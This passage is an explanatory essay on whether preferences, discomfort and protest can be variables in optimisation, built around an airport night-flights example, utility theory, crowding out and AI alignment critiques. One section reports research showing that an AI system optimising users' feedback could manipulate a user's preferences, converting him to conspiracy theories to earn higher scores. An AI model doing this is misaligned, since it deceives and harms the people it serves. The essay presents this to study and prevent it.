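# Can human preferences, discomfort and protest be treated as variables in an optimisation problem?

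## What an optimisation problem is and where people appear in it

Mathematical optimisation uses calculation to find the best of a set of permitted options. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, date the rise of linear programming, one of its main branches, to the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union looked for the best large-scale plans possible on a limited budget, for anything from wood production to the allocation of air forces. Engineers and managers now use such methods to draw up timetables, pick investments and steer aircraft. Most of these plans affect people, who have preferences about them, suffer from them and sometimes obstruct them. A modeller who wants to include any of this in the mathematics has to decide where in the problem to put it.

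People can appear in only a few parts of an optimisation problem. Every problem has an objective, the quantity that the optimiser (a person, a firm or an algorithm) tries to make as large or as small as possible. It also has at least one decision variable, a quantity the optimiser is free to choose. It usually has constraints, conditions that every acceptable solution must meet, even when meeting them worsens the objective. And it has parameters, quantities the optimiser must take as given. For a delivery firm, the objective might be fuel burnt, the decision variable the route, the constraint that every parcel arrives by six, and the parameters the distances between stops. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, presents students with a division of labour in which the user states what she wants and an algorithm then decides what to do.

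Three more terms describe how a model relates to the world. Noise, in statistics, is variation that a model attributes to chance and leaves unexplained. ICAO (2019), the United Nations' aviation agency, published a plot of 63 surveys of annoyance with aircraft, covering more than 100,000 people. A curve fitted through the points predicted the share of highly annoyed residents very poorly at most airports. Anyone using that curve is treating whatever makes one town more annoyed than another at the same sound level as statistical noise. A disturbance is an outside force that a controller is designed to cancel or withstand, such as a gust of wind for an autopilot. A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for one that nobody can observe directly, as a count of complaints may stand in for lost sleep.

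### An airport and a hundred households

Suppose an airport has to choose n, the number of flights it runs each night. Each additional flight is worth a little less to the airport than the one before, and n flights are worth 20n − n²/2 in total. A hundred households live nearby. Each flight causes a discomfort of 0.05 to each of the ninety households farther from the runway, and 0.55 to each of the ten under the flight path. One flight therefore causes a total discomfort of 90 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.55 = 10, and n flights cause 10n.

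The objective is the airport's gain minus the households' discomfort:

20n − n²/2 − 10n = 10n − n²/2

The tenth flight adds 10.5 to the airport's gain and 10 to the households' discomfort, while an eleventh would add only 9.5 to the gain and another 10 to the discomfort, so the best number of flights is n = 10. At that point the airport gains 150, the households lose 100, and the net value is 50. Each of the ninety households bears 0.5 a night, and each of the other ten bears 5.5.

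Subtracting discomfort from airport gain assumes that a unit of each counts equally, but nothing in the problem establishes this. If a unit of discomfort should count double, the discomfort from each flight counts as 20 and no flight is worth running. If it should count for a twelfth as much, the best number of flights is about 19.

*Aircraft noise more damaging to wellbeing than previously thought* (New Economics Foundation, 2026) describes a study for the UK Department for Transport that put the loss to a household from one extra decibel of aircraft noise at about £900 a year, twelve times the £75 used in the government's own guidance. The gap is wider for night-time noise above 49 decibels, at least £3,100 against £110. The new figures estimate how much extra income would make up for the lost wellbeing, and other methods could give other figures. A model of night flights would produce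 very different recommendations depending on which set of figures it used, even with the same flights and residents. A household's preferences also may not fit a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers.

### Suffering, objecting and getting in the way

The 0.05 and the 0.55 measure discomfort, which is how bad a situation feels to the person in it, whether or not they say so. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, and a modeller who infers discomfort from preferences will be wrong in cases like the following two. A baggage handler who lives under the flight path may sleep terribly and still want the flights to continue because his job depends on them. His neighbour may sleep through all ten and want them stopped because of their effect on the climate.

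To protest is to tell others that something is objectionable, and plenty of discomfort never leads to protest. *Intrusive community noises yield more complaints* cites two older estimates. A 1995 volume edited by Berglund and Lindvall held that only 5 to 10 per cent of residents exposed to noise commonly complain or take similar action, while Borsky (1969) found 20 to 23 per cent. These are shares of everyone exposed, including people who do not mind the noise, so they do not measure how many people are bothered but stay silent. Because most residents do not complain, researchers survey them directly. The Civil Aviation Authority (2026), Britain's aviation regulator, sent questionnaires to a random sample of people living near airports, which reaches those who would never have complained.

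People also protest about discomfort that is not their own. Someone who can't hear aircraft from home can make the same argument for tighter rules on night flights as someone who can. *Night flights in Europe* (Lloyd, 2026) presents a study by the Aviation Environment Federation, a British campaign body, for UECNA, which represents people living under flight paths across Europe. The study covers 31 airports, which averaged 24,634 night flights each in 2025. About half restrict flying at night, but none for the full eight hours from 23:00 to 07:00.

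Resistance is any action that obstructs a plan, with or without a stated objection. A landowner who keeps failing to return the airport's calls about a strip of grass is resisting, even without protesting. A resident's letter to the newspaper is a protest but not resistance, because it doesn't obstruct anything.

### Where a household can go in the model

A modeller who has all this in front of her can give a household any of the following roles.

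| Role | What it looks like at the airport |
|---|---|
| Term in the objective | The household's 0.05 or 0.55 per flight comes off the total, and a large enough gain to the airport outweighs it. |
| Constraint | No schedule may put more than a fixed discomfort on any household, whatever the airport loses by it. |
| Noise | The household is angrier than its neighbours at the same sound level, and the analyst puts the difference down to chance. |
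| Disturbance | The household joins a blockade of the access road, and the operations desk works to get the flights back on time. |
| Evidence about the objective | The household's objection makes the modeller doubt the 0.05, or doubt that the formula had the right terms in it. |
| Decision variable | The airport chooses how much the household minds, along with the number of flights. |

The same act can belong in different rows depending on who receives it. In its October 2025 decision on night flights, the Department for Transport recorded strong opposition from communities and local authorities around Stansted, north of London, to removing the government-set limits there, because they feared more night flights would follow. The Department discussed this opposition as a reason to keep the limits, though an official could have treated it as a delay to manage. The limits stayed in place. York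 Aviation's *The Socio-Economic Impacts of Night Flying* (2026), a consultants' study for the Department, lists Stansted's allowance up to October 2028 as 5,600 night movements each winter and 8,100 each summer.

### Two meanings of "variable"

In statistics, a variable is anything that can take different values, such as age, income or the sound level at a bedroom window. In optimisation, the word usually has a narrower meaning. Boyd and Vandenberghe define the variable as the thing "to be chosen", although in their slides on worst-case analysis the variables are "actions or parameters out of our control". So a planner who says she treats residents' preferences as a variable may mean that she has measured them and lets them differ from house to house, or that the airport is free to change them.

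The best number of flights depends on whether discomfort is a parameter or a decision variable. Let c be the total discomfort per flight, which was 10 above. If c is a parameter, the airport does best by running 20 − c flights, for a net value of (20 − c)²/2, which gives 10 flights and 50 as before. Now suppose c is a second decision variable and the formula includes no penalty for lowering it. The net value grows as c falls, so the solver (the algorithm that finds the answer) sets c to zero and chooses 20 flights, for a net value of 200. Triple glazing would lower c, but so might a campaign to persuade people that they are oversensitive, and nothing in the formula distinguishes the two.

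When a preference enters the problem as a parameter, the solver cannot change its value. The preference is respected only in that limited sense, because the modeller may still have given the value a tiny weight.

Software that learns from its users can slip from one meaning to the other without anyone deciding that it should. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual methods for making AI systems act on people's preferences treat those preferences as fixed, even when the system can change them. In their toy example, a system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores the first exposure at −100, but once converted he scores each further one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him whenever it has more than two steps, and his later scores will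 all be sincere. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that the incentive can arise. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also compare eight objectives for people whose preferences change, and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) offers a formal test for the problem, which is to draw a diagram of what affects what and check whether the optimiser could gain by controlling the quantity in question. A system that recommends posts to collect clicks fails the test for its users' opinions, because changing those opinions can bring more clicks. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes a role that is not among the six in my table.

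A quantity counts as "delicate" there if the optimiser should respond to it but never use it as a means. In the example given, a person is standing on the short path to an ice-cream. A naive optimiser pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A better one takes the long way round when someone is in the way and the short path when it is free. An airport that treated tolerance as delicate could add a flight because residents had stopped minding, but could not choose a schedule in order to make them stop minding.

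### Choices that come before the calculation

Someone has to assign these roles before any calculation can start, so the calculation cannot assign them. Laufer and colleagues argue that each assignment is a value judgement. Writing an objective means deciding whose gains and losses count and how heavily. Naming the decision variable means deciding who is in charge, without asking whether they should be. In the airport example, the airport controls n from the first line, and the hundred households appear only through the effects of its choice on them. The clearest real cases that Laufer and colleagues cite are staffing tools that let warehouse managers, rather than the workers themselves, balance workers' discomfort and risk against efficiency.

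The choice between objective and constraint matters just as much. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. Private firms can maximise profit, subject to a contract that guarantees some service to poor neighbourhoods, or a public agency can maximise access, subject to a budget. Both versions include access and money, but a constraint gives no reason to do better than the minimum, so the firms will tend to provide only the service the contract requires. In the airport example, the airport runs five flights if it maximises its gain with the households' total discomfort capped at 50, but three if it minimises discomfort while keeping a gain of at least 50. Those limits are arbitrary, and someone has to choose them too.

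Residents sometimes dispute the objective itself. The Department for Transport consulted on a draft objective for aircraft noise at night, which was to limit harm to health "whilst supporting sustainable growth". Individuals who strongly disagreed with it in the online survey commonly complained that the wording failed to put the health of local communities first. A better estimate of the cost of a decibel would not have answered them, because they disagreed with the purpose it would serve.

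Calling a decision "optimal" is therefore a weak defence of it. Laufer and colleagues note that swapping "maximise" for "minimise" turns the worst plan into an optimal one, and that a modeller with enough freedom to choose the objective and constraints can make any decision optimal. They do not conclude that people should stop optimising. An official who decides by instinct also ranks interests and assumes that the choice is hers, but she leaves no formula for others to dispute.

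### What happens to whatever is left out

The practical reason to include discomfort in a model is that anything the objective omits usually has no effect on the result. If the objective in the example leaves out the households, the airport runs 20 flights. The airport gains 200 and the households lose 200, but the objective includes only the gain.

York Aviation's study shows how this can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. It estimates that a full ban on scheduled flights in the regulated night period at Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted would cost £11.7 billion in "socio-economic welfare" over ten years, and that removing all the restrictions would gain about £0.6 billion. Welfare here covers passengers, cargo users, airlines, airports and the government. The consultants state that environmental costs were outside their remit and belong to separate research, such as the Department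 for Transport's *Aviation Night Noise Effects (ANNE) study*, which looks at residents' own reports of disturbed sleep and annoyance. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but anyone who argues for abolishing the limits by quoting the £0.6 billion alone leaves out the effect on residents' sleep.

Sometimes an effect is left out because there is no approved method for calculating it. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Night flight restrictions at the designated airports 2017 2022* (2017), an official review of the government's calculations, records that the Department put a monetary value on sleep disturbance but left other health effects, such as heart disease, out of the net present value (future costs and benefits added up in today's money). The Department had rough estimates of these effects but no approved way to calculate them, so they counted as zero in the total.

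Officials can overrule the total. The Department for Transport's *Night flight restrictions at the designated airports 2017 2022 impact assessment* recommended an option with a negative monetised value because unpriced benefits, including more certainty for local communities, were held to make up for it. A solver working through thousands of schedules will not make that kind of correction, which took a person who knew what the total left out and was willing to act on it.

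People who don't complain often gain the most from having their discomfort measured. At ten flights a night, the ninety outlying households bear 0.5 units each, which is hardly worth a letter of complaint, but together they bear 45 of the 100 units of discomfort. An airport that counted only the ten households under the flight path, who are the most likely to complain, would count 5.5 units of discomfort per flight instead of 10 and run fourteen or fifteen flights a night.

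## When preferences can be written as numbers

The airport example gave each household a number for every extra flight and then added those numbers up as if they were pounds. Economists call such numbers utilities, and have worked out what conditions a person's preferences must meet for a utility function to represent them. The function must give higher numbers to options the person prefers and equal numbers to options she likes equally.

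### What a utility function asks of a person

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe preferences as answers to an imaginary questionnaire about every pair of options. For each pair, the person says that she prefers one, prefers the other, or finds them equally desirable. Her preferences are complete if she can give one of these answers for every pair, and "I can't say" is not an allowed answer. A resident with complete preferences can rank eleven night flights and a new bypass against nine night flights and a closed library.

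Transitivity requires that if she likes two flights at least as much as five, and five at least as much as ten, she also likes two at least as much as ten. Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire online with 36 questions about nine holiday packages. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had answered, and only 15 per cent of them were fully consistent. The median respondent broke transitivity in six of the 84 sets of three packages. A quarter of respondents contradicted themselves over three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same weekend with its features listed in a different order.

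The questionnaire was long and tiring, and Osborne and Rubinstein remark that people tend to be embarrassed by such contradictions and change their answers. So transitivity is better as a standard people accept than as a description of what they do. A practical argument for it is that someone whose preferences run in a circle would pay a little to swap each option for the next, and would end up with her original option and less money.

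If the number of options is finite, completeness and transitivity are enough for a person's preferences to be written as numbers. We can give 1 to the options the person likes least, 2 to the least-liked of those that remain, and so on until every option has a number.

Hours of sleep and sums of money can vary smoothly, so there may be infinitely many options, and this procedure may never finish. Economists then usually also assume continuity, which means that if someone prefers one option to another, a small enough change to either will not reverse her preference. A resident who doesn't mind flights before midnight but is outraged by one at exactly midnight breaks this rule. Her preferences might still have a utility function, but it would have a jump. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over quantities like these always have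 a continuous utility function.

### Numbers that rank and numbers that measure

A utility function built in this way contains only a ranking. Any other numbers in the same order would represent the same person equally well. This is a serious problem for the airport, where every household prefers fewer flights to more. Squaring each household's discomfort leaves those rankings unchanged, but it changes the total discomfort from 10n to 3.25n² and lowers the best number of flights from ten to three.

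The airport therefore needs cardinal utilities, which are numbers whose differences measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Caldini (2022), in *On the notion of measurable utility*, gives conditions under which they exist. The person has to be able to compare changes from one option to another, as well as the options themselves. For example, she might say that going from ten flights to five would be a bigger improvement than going from five to none.

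John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived cardinal utilities from choices involving gambles. Suppose a resident's best outcome is no flights, with a utility of 1, and her worst is twenty flights, with a utility of 0. An interviewer offers her a choice between ten flights for certain and a gamble between none and twenty. If she is indifferent when the chance of no flights is 70 per cent, ten flights has a utility of 0.7. She then ranks any gamble by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Only the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

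This method needs one more condition, called independence. If she prefers A to B, she must also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds, whatever C is. C is the same in both gambles, so it should make no difference.

Many people violate independence. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais compared a certain million with a gamble that pays five million with a probability of 10 per cent, one million with 89 per cent and nothing with 1 per cent. Many people who take the certain million also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. This combination violates independence, because the second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of a million removed from both options. People seem to value certainty for its own sake, and residents may well value knowing which nights will be quiet in the same way.

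Utilities measured with gambles also combine how a person feels about an outcome with how she feels about risk. The resident's 0.7 may mean that ten flights hardly bother her, or that she dislikes taking risks. Neither method makes one household's unit of utility equal to another's.

### When nothing makes up for lost quiet

Suppose a resident says that no amount of money would make up for lost quiet, and means it literally. She always picks the arrangement with more quiet, however small the difference, and considers the payment only when the quiet is equal. Economists call her preferences lexicographic because they work like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but if quiet and money can both take any value on a continuous scale, no utility function can represent them.

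Debreu's proof takes up one footnote of a 1954 paper, and *Chapter 1, Consumer Theory*, a set of answers for economics students, warns that the footnote is short but not easy. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, gives a simpler version, which goes like this for the resident:

1. Suppose she does have a utility function. At any given level of quiet she prefers £2 to £1, so £2 gets the higher number, and there is a gap on the number line between the two.
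2. Every level of quiet has a gap like this. The gaps never overlap, because she prefers more quiet with £1 to less quiet with £2, so the gap for the higher level lies entirely above the gap for the lower one.
3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, and because the gaps don't overlap, each has a fraction of its own.
4. A mathematician can put all the fractions in a numbered list, but no numbered list can include every point on a continuous scale. There are more levels of quiet than fractions to go round, so the function cannot exist.

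This may not matter much in practice, because real measurements come in steps. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a customer who wants above all to sit as far back as possible, and then as far to the left as possible. Her preferences are lexicographic, but the numbers 1 to 2,000 can represent them. The same can work for the resident. If the airport measures quiet in whole minutes and pays in whole pounds up to £10,000, her utility can be 10,001 times the minutes plus the pounds.

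But the weight of 10,001 depends on the largest payment the airport might make. If the airport raises its top offer to £20,000, the old formula implies that she would sell a minute of quiet for that amount. She wouldn't, so the modeller has to raise the weight again. The exchange rate in the formula therefore doesn't measure what she would accept.

A modeller can also use several numbers instead of one. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives a list of utilities in order of priority. An optimiser can find the best solutions for the first utility and use the second to break ties, but ties are rare, so the second seldom affects the result. In the airport example, the optimiser would choose no flights if the households' discomfort came first and twenty if the airport's gain came first, however large the loss to the other side.

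Few people can have fully lexicographic preferences, since the resident would have to give up her last pound for another second of quiet. Someone who says "no amount of money" more likely means that there is a level of sleep she won't go below, which is better expressed as a constraint.

### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Completeness fails in more familiar situations. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the case of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. He found neither option better, and the small-improvement argument, which the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang made well known, suggests that the two weren't equal either. Suppose the student learns that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought, and he is still torn. If the options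 had been equal, this improvement would have made enlisting the better choice.

Raz calls such options incommensurable. Chang thinks people can compare them and find them "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Some philosophers instead think one option is better and the student just doesn't know which. Wang replies that the student would be torn even if he could predict exactly what each choice would lead to. That seems true of the student to me, but it rests on intuition about a case nobody can test.

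Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) showed that a person with incomplete preferences can still have a utility function of a weaker kind. If she prefers A to B, A gets the higher number, but A may also get the higher number when she cannot compare them. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), used a set of utility functions instead. The person likes A at least as much as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility.

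A woman is choosing a house and cares about being near her mother and about quiet. She can't say exactly how much each matters, but she is sure that nearness should get between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight.

| House | Nearness | Quiet | Utility with 60% on nearness | Utility with 40% on nearness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near her mother | 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Quiet village | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
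| Quiet village, better windows | 3 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Next door to her mother, by the runway | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The two utility functions express the small-improvement argument in numbers. They rank the first two houses differently, so she has no preference between them. Better windows raise the village house's utility under both functions, but still only one function ranks it above the house near her mother.

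Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot recognise hard choices like these. Engineers usually give such an agent several objectives in one of two ways. They can weight the objectives and add them up, which always produces a winner or a tie, or they can look for Pareto optimal options, meaning those that no other option beats on one objective without doing worse on another. But two options can both be Pareto optimal when they are equal, when they are incommensurable, or when one is plainly better. Wang's extreme example of the last case is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake.

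A set of utility functions does better, although somebody still has to decide which functions belong in it. If two options are equal, all the functions give them equal scores, and if they are incommensurable, the functions rank them differently. The house by the runway is Pareto optimal because it scores highest on nearness, but both functions score it below the house near her mother, so the optimiser can discard it. Wang's argument is therefore stronger against the two usual methods than against using numbers at all, and Wang explores a remedy that combines an ensemble of systems.

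Optimisation still can't settle the choice between the house near her mother and the village house with better windows. It also gives little help to an airport planner who is unsure how much weight to give discomfort. Every number of flights from zero to nineteen is best at some weight in the range tried earlier, from a twelfth to double, so the planner can rule out only twenty or more.

Engineers sometimes accept this and leave the final choice to people. Wang describes a study that simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States and recorded deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances. The researchers eliminated any rule that did worse than another on every measure that mattered, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. People can also resolve a hard choice by thinking about it until they form a preference, even without learning new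 facts. Wang doubts that current AI agents can do this, because an agent would have to change its own objectives, and it's unclear how far people should let it do that.

Incomplete preferences can also lead a person into a bad sequence of choices. The woman might give up the village house with better windows for the one near her mother, then give that up for the village house without better windows. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with a worse house than she started with. She can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that a rational agent's preferences need not fit a utility function.

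### When an offer of money makes things worse

If discomfort has a price, some payment can cancel it. At ten flights a night, the airport could pay every household exactly what it loses and still keep 50. Pricing discomfort this way assumes that enough money offsets any objection, and that adding money never makes an offer less attractive.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, tested this by asking 305 Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community, first without compensation and then with it. Acceptance fell from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent. That is a drop from about 155 people to 75, so at least 80 must have withdrawn their consent when offered money. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the research, also reports another survey of 206 residents, in which acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent.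 The size of the offer made no difference.

The idea behind the survey came from Richard Titmuss, who claimed in 1970 that paying blood donors undermines their sense of civic duty. In discussing his claim, the economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow both assumed that the effect of a payment would add to the effect of altruism. In Switzerland, the effect of payment seems to have replaced that of altruism, which economists call crowding out. However, the respondents were only answering an interviewer, and none of them had to live next to a repository or turn down real money.

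Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, ran experiments on people with far more at stake: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in question, but some refused any trade, however great the benefit to their people. Ginges and colleagues call this group moral absolutists. They made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and roughly 80 per cent of the refugees.

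Each participant then responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, the basic version asked settlers to accept that Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank. The second version added a payment from the United States to Israel of $1 billion a year for a hundred years. In the third, the Palestinians would instead give up any claim to their right of return, which is sacred to them. In one of the student experiments, the basic version had Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second version added $1,000 a year for each Palestinian family for ten years, and the third instead added a formal declaration that Israel was giving up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

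A material incentive reduced anger and support for violence among settlers and students who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists. This happened even when the incentive offered to settlers was a life in peace and prosperity, free of the threat of war, rather than money.

Symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. They cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three quarters. The concessions didn't make people more confident that the deal would work, so greater hope of peace is unlikely to explain the drop in hostility.

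All of these deals were hypothetical. The participants decided for themselves whether to rule out every trade, so the experiments can't show what made the issue sacred. Other researchers had found, mostly with American undergraduates, that people abandon supposedly sacred values when keeping them requires a large enough sacrifice. Ginges and colleagues don't claim that sacred values are infinitely valuable either, since people do trade one against another. They found that the offers they tested made things worse. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review from the same line of research, still supports that conclusion and warns that trying to buy off committed adversaries "could well backfire".

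### Whether a richer utility function could fit these results

An economist can fit the Swiss result by adding a term, k, for the satisfaction a resident loses when a civic duty becomes a paid service. Let b be her willingness to accept the repository without payment, and m the value of the money to her. She accepts without payment if b is positive, and with payment if b + m − k is positive, so the offer makes her less willing whenever k is larger than m. If b is 2, k is 10 and m is 3, she would accept the repository without payment but refuse it with payment.

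This version predicts that a large enough payment, such as m = 9, would make her accept the site again. The surveys found no sign of this at the amounts offered, but k may have been larger than all of them. A different utility function fits just as well. Residents may have taken the offer as a hint that the site was more dangerous than they had thought, which would lower b. The fall in acceptance alone can't show which explanation is right, but the difference matters when deciding how to respond. Better evidence of safety might reassure someone who fears the site, but it would do little for someone who dislikes being paid.

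A utility function needs more terms to fit the sacred-values results, such as a loss from insult that grows with the size of the offer and a benefit from seeing the other side give up something it holds sacred. Adding these terms is mathematically valid. But if a modeller can add a term after every surprising answer, she can fit some utility function to any answer to any offer, and she can't predict what people will do.

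The extra terms are useful only if she can say in advance when they apply. Ginges and colleagues partly did this. They predicted that incentives would backfire among people who rule out every trade, and they identified those people from a separate answer. Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, similarly claims that crowding out happens "under identifiable conditions". A survey of the evidence, which Frey co-wrote, concludes that the effect is real and can outweigh the ordinary effect of a price in specific cases, which implies that often it doesn't. Before an airport offers to pay residents for noise, it needs to find out whether crowding out would outweigh the price effect there, and it can't learn that from a utility function estimated from house prices.

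### Preferences as a target for AI

The same questions come up in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act in line with human values. Developers often train these systems by having people compare pairs of answers, fitting a numerical score to the comparisons and adjusting the system to score higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the thinking behind this "preferentist". It holds that people act roughly as if maximising a utility function, and that rational agents maximise expected utility. On this view, an AI system should satisfy the preferences of the person it is aligned with, or their combined preferences if it is aligned with many people.

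Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disagree with all of this, mainly because people construct preferences from values and reasons, often on the spot, and a score discards the reasons. A single score also can't represent incomplete preferences, and it is unclear which preferences a system should satisfy when they change over time or conflict between situations. Expected utility theory also doesn't rule out cruel preferences, because a sadist with consistent preferences satisfies every axiom.

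"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate these standards. It still accepts learning a score from people's choices for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value off against another.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) take the argument further in *Full-Stack Alignment*. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure, but her ranking is the same either way. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another the reverse, the rankings make this look like a difference in taste, even though both groups have reasons they could argue about. Economists have tried to fix the problem by excluding choices people make while addicted or badly informed. Edelman and colleagues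 reply that deciding what counts as addicted or badly informed requires a judgement that no preference ordering contains.

They want "thick" models of value, which would record why people care about something and how their values support one another. They also criticise writing values down as plain text for a language model to interpret, because text alone doesn't show whether something is a value or a slogan. But they admit that thick models are "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

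It's also unclear whether role-based standards would get rid of utilities. A good assistant sometimes has to choose between a frank answer and a kind one. A developer who trains it by scoring its answers is still using a number, although the number now measures how well an answer meets the standard. That may well be a better thing to measure, but the scoring would still have to deal with incomparable options and with values that people refuse to trade off.

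### The case for keeping the numbers

Some of the criticism targets claims that economists don't need to make. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that describing someone with a utility function doesn't imply that she has one in her head. The function only has to match her ranking, and for many purposes a ranking is enough. Edelman and colleagues list school choice schemes among their examples of preferentist design, but a family applying to schools typically hands in an ordered list, without anyone having to work out how much more it likes the first school than the second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves call the assumption that people maximise their preferences "wildly successful" as a foundation for economics.

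The best argument for utilities is that an official who decides by instinct is still making trade-offs, and may be making them inconsistently. Suppose she allows fifteen flights at one airport and five at an identical one. She has acted as if a unit of the households' discomfort were worth half a unit of the airport's gain in the first case and one and a half units in the second. Without numbers, she would be unlikely to notice that running ten flights at each would raise the airports' combined gain from 275 to 300 while causing the same total discomfort.

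The experiments on sacred values also support utility models for many participants. Fifty-four per cent of the settlers strongly opposed giving up land but didn't rule it out under all circumstances. When the offer improved, this group became less angry and less willing to support violence. A negotiator could have predicted this by first asking people whether they would ever accept a trade.

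## How discomfort is measured

An engineer designing an office can't ask its future workers what they would give up for a warmer room, so she uses a formula to estimate how they will feel. Researchers developed the formula by putting other people in rooms, asking how they felt, and relating their answers to physical conditions such as temperature. The airport's 0.05 and 0.55 per flight would come from a similar formula for sound.

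### Predicting whether a room will feel too warm

The standard formula for indoor temperature is the predicted mean vote, or PMV, which the Danish engineer Ole Fanger developed around 1970. It predicts the average answer a large group would give on a seven-point scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). Four of its inputs describe the room: air temperature, the temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed and humidity. The other two describe the occupants: how much heat their activity produces and how well their clothes insulate them.

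Fanger's method compares the heat a body produces with the heat it would lose in a given room if its skin temperature and sweating stayed at comfortable levels. The bigger the mismatch, the further the predicted mean vote (PMV) is from zero. Fanger used experiments in climate chambers to determine how much a given mismatch changes the PMV. The calculation doesn't use the occupants' own opinions, so an engineer can work out the PMV of a building that doesn't exist yet.

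A second formula turns the average vote into the predicted percentage dissatisfied, or PPD:

PPD = 100 − 95·exp(−0.03353·PMV⁴ − 0.2179·PMV²)

"Dissatisfied" means voting at least two points away from neutral. If the PMV is 0, the exponential equals 1 and the PPD is 100 − 95 = 5 per cent. If the PMV is 1, meaning "slightly warm", the exponential is about 0.778 and the PPD is 100 − 73.9 = 26.1 per cent. A PMV of −1 gives the same result because both powers of the PMV are even. Building standards commonly specify a PMV between −0.5 and +0.5, which keeps the PPD to about 10 per cent or less.

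The minimum of 5 per cent comes from the 95 in the formula, which Fanger fitted to his data. People wearing the same clothes in the same room still differ in how warm they feel, so a temperature that is neutral on average is too warm for some of them and too cool for others. This limits how well a single temperature can suit a group, but not how comfortable each person could be with her own fan or heater.

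The PPD also depends only on the average vote, so it assumes that votes are spread around that average much as they were in the experiments. Suppose half the people in an office vote −2 and the other half +2. The average is 0, so the formula gives a PPD of 5 per cent, even though everyone is dissatisfied.

Cheung and colleagues (2019) tested both formulas on the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, a large collection of surveys from real buildings. The PMV matched occupants' votes only 34 per cent of the time and was wrong by about one point on average. The PPD didn't predict dissatisfaction well either. Matching individual votes is a hard test for a formula meant to predict a group's average, but a simple model using only air temperature did better on the same database.

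### Discomfort as distance from a preferred plan

Scheduling software often uses a much simpler measure. In multi-agent scheduling, each household has a program, or agent, that negotiates on its behalf over when to charge the car or run the dishwasher. The household states a preferred plan, and the modeller defines the household's discomfort as the distance between that plan and the one it gets. If the distance is the square of the delay in hours, a household that wants to run its dishwasher at 19:00 has a discomfort of 1 if it runs at 20:00 and 9 if it runs at 22:00.

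Measuring discomfort as the squared gap between preferred and actual start times needs no climate chamber, but it assumes a lot. Squaring makes one delay of three hours as bad as nine delays of one hour, which nobody has checked with the household. Starting the dishwasher three hours early counts the same as starting it three hours late, even if the dishes aren't dirty yet. The preferred plan always scores zero discomfort, even if it is a bad one. For example, a cleaner who works evenings may ask for 02:00 because that is when she gets home, and her score will still be zero.

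Households can also gain by misreporting what they want. Suppose a household wants its dishwasher to run at 19:00 and the grid operator prefers 22:00. The software picks the time that minimises the sum of the squared distances, in hours, to the household's requested time and the operator's preferred time. If the household asks for 19:00, it gets 20:30. If it asks for 16:00, it gets the 19:00 it wanted, but the model records a discomfort of 9.

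The distance is also the same whether the household offered to wait until 22:00 to help its neighbours or the electricity company imposed the delay without asking. Research on noise suggests that this difference matters.

### How much of annoyance the sound level explains

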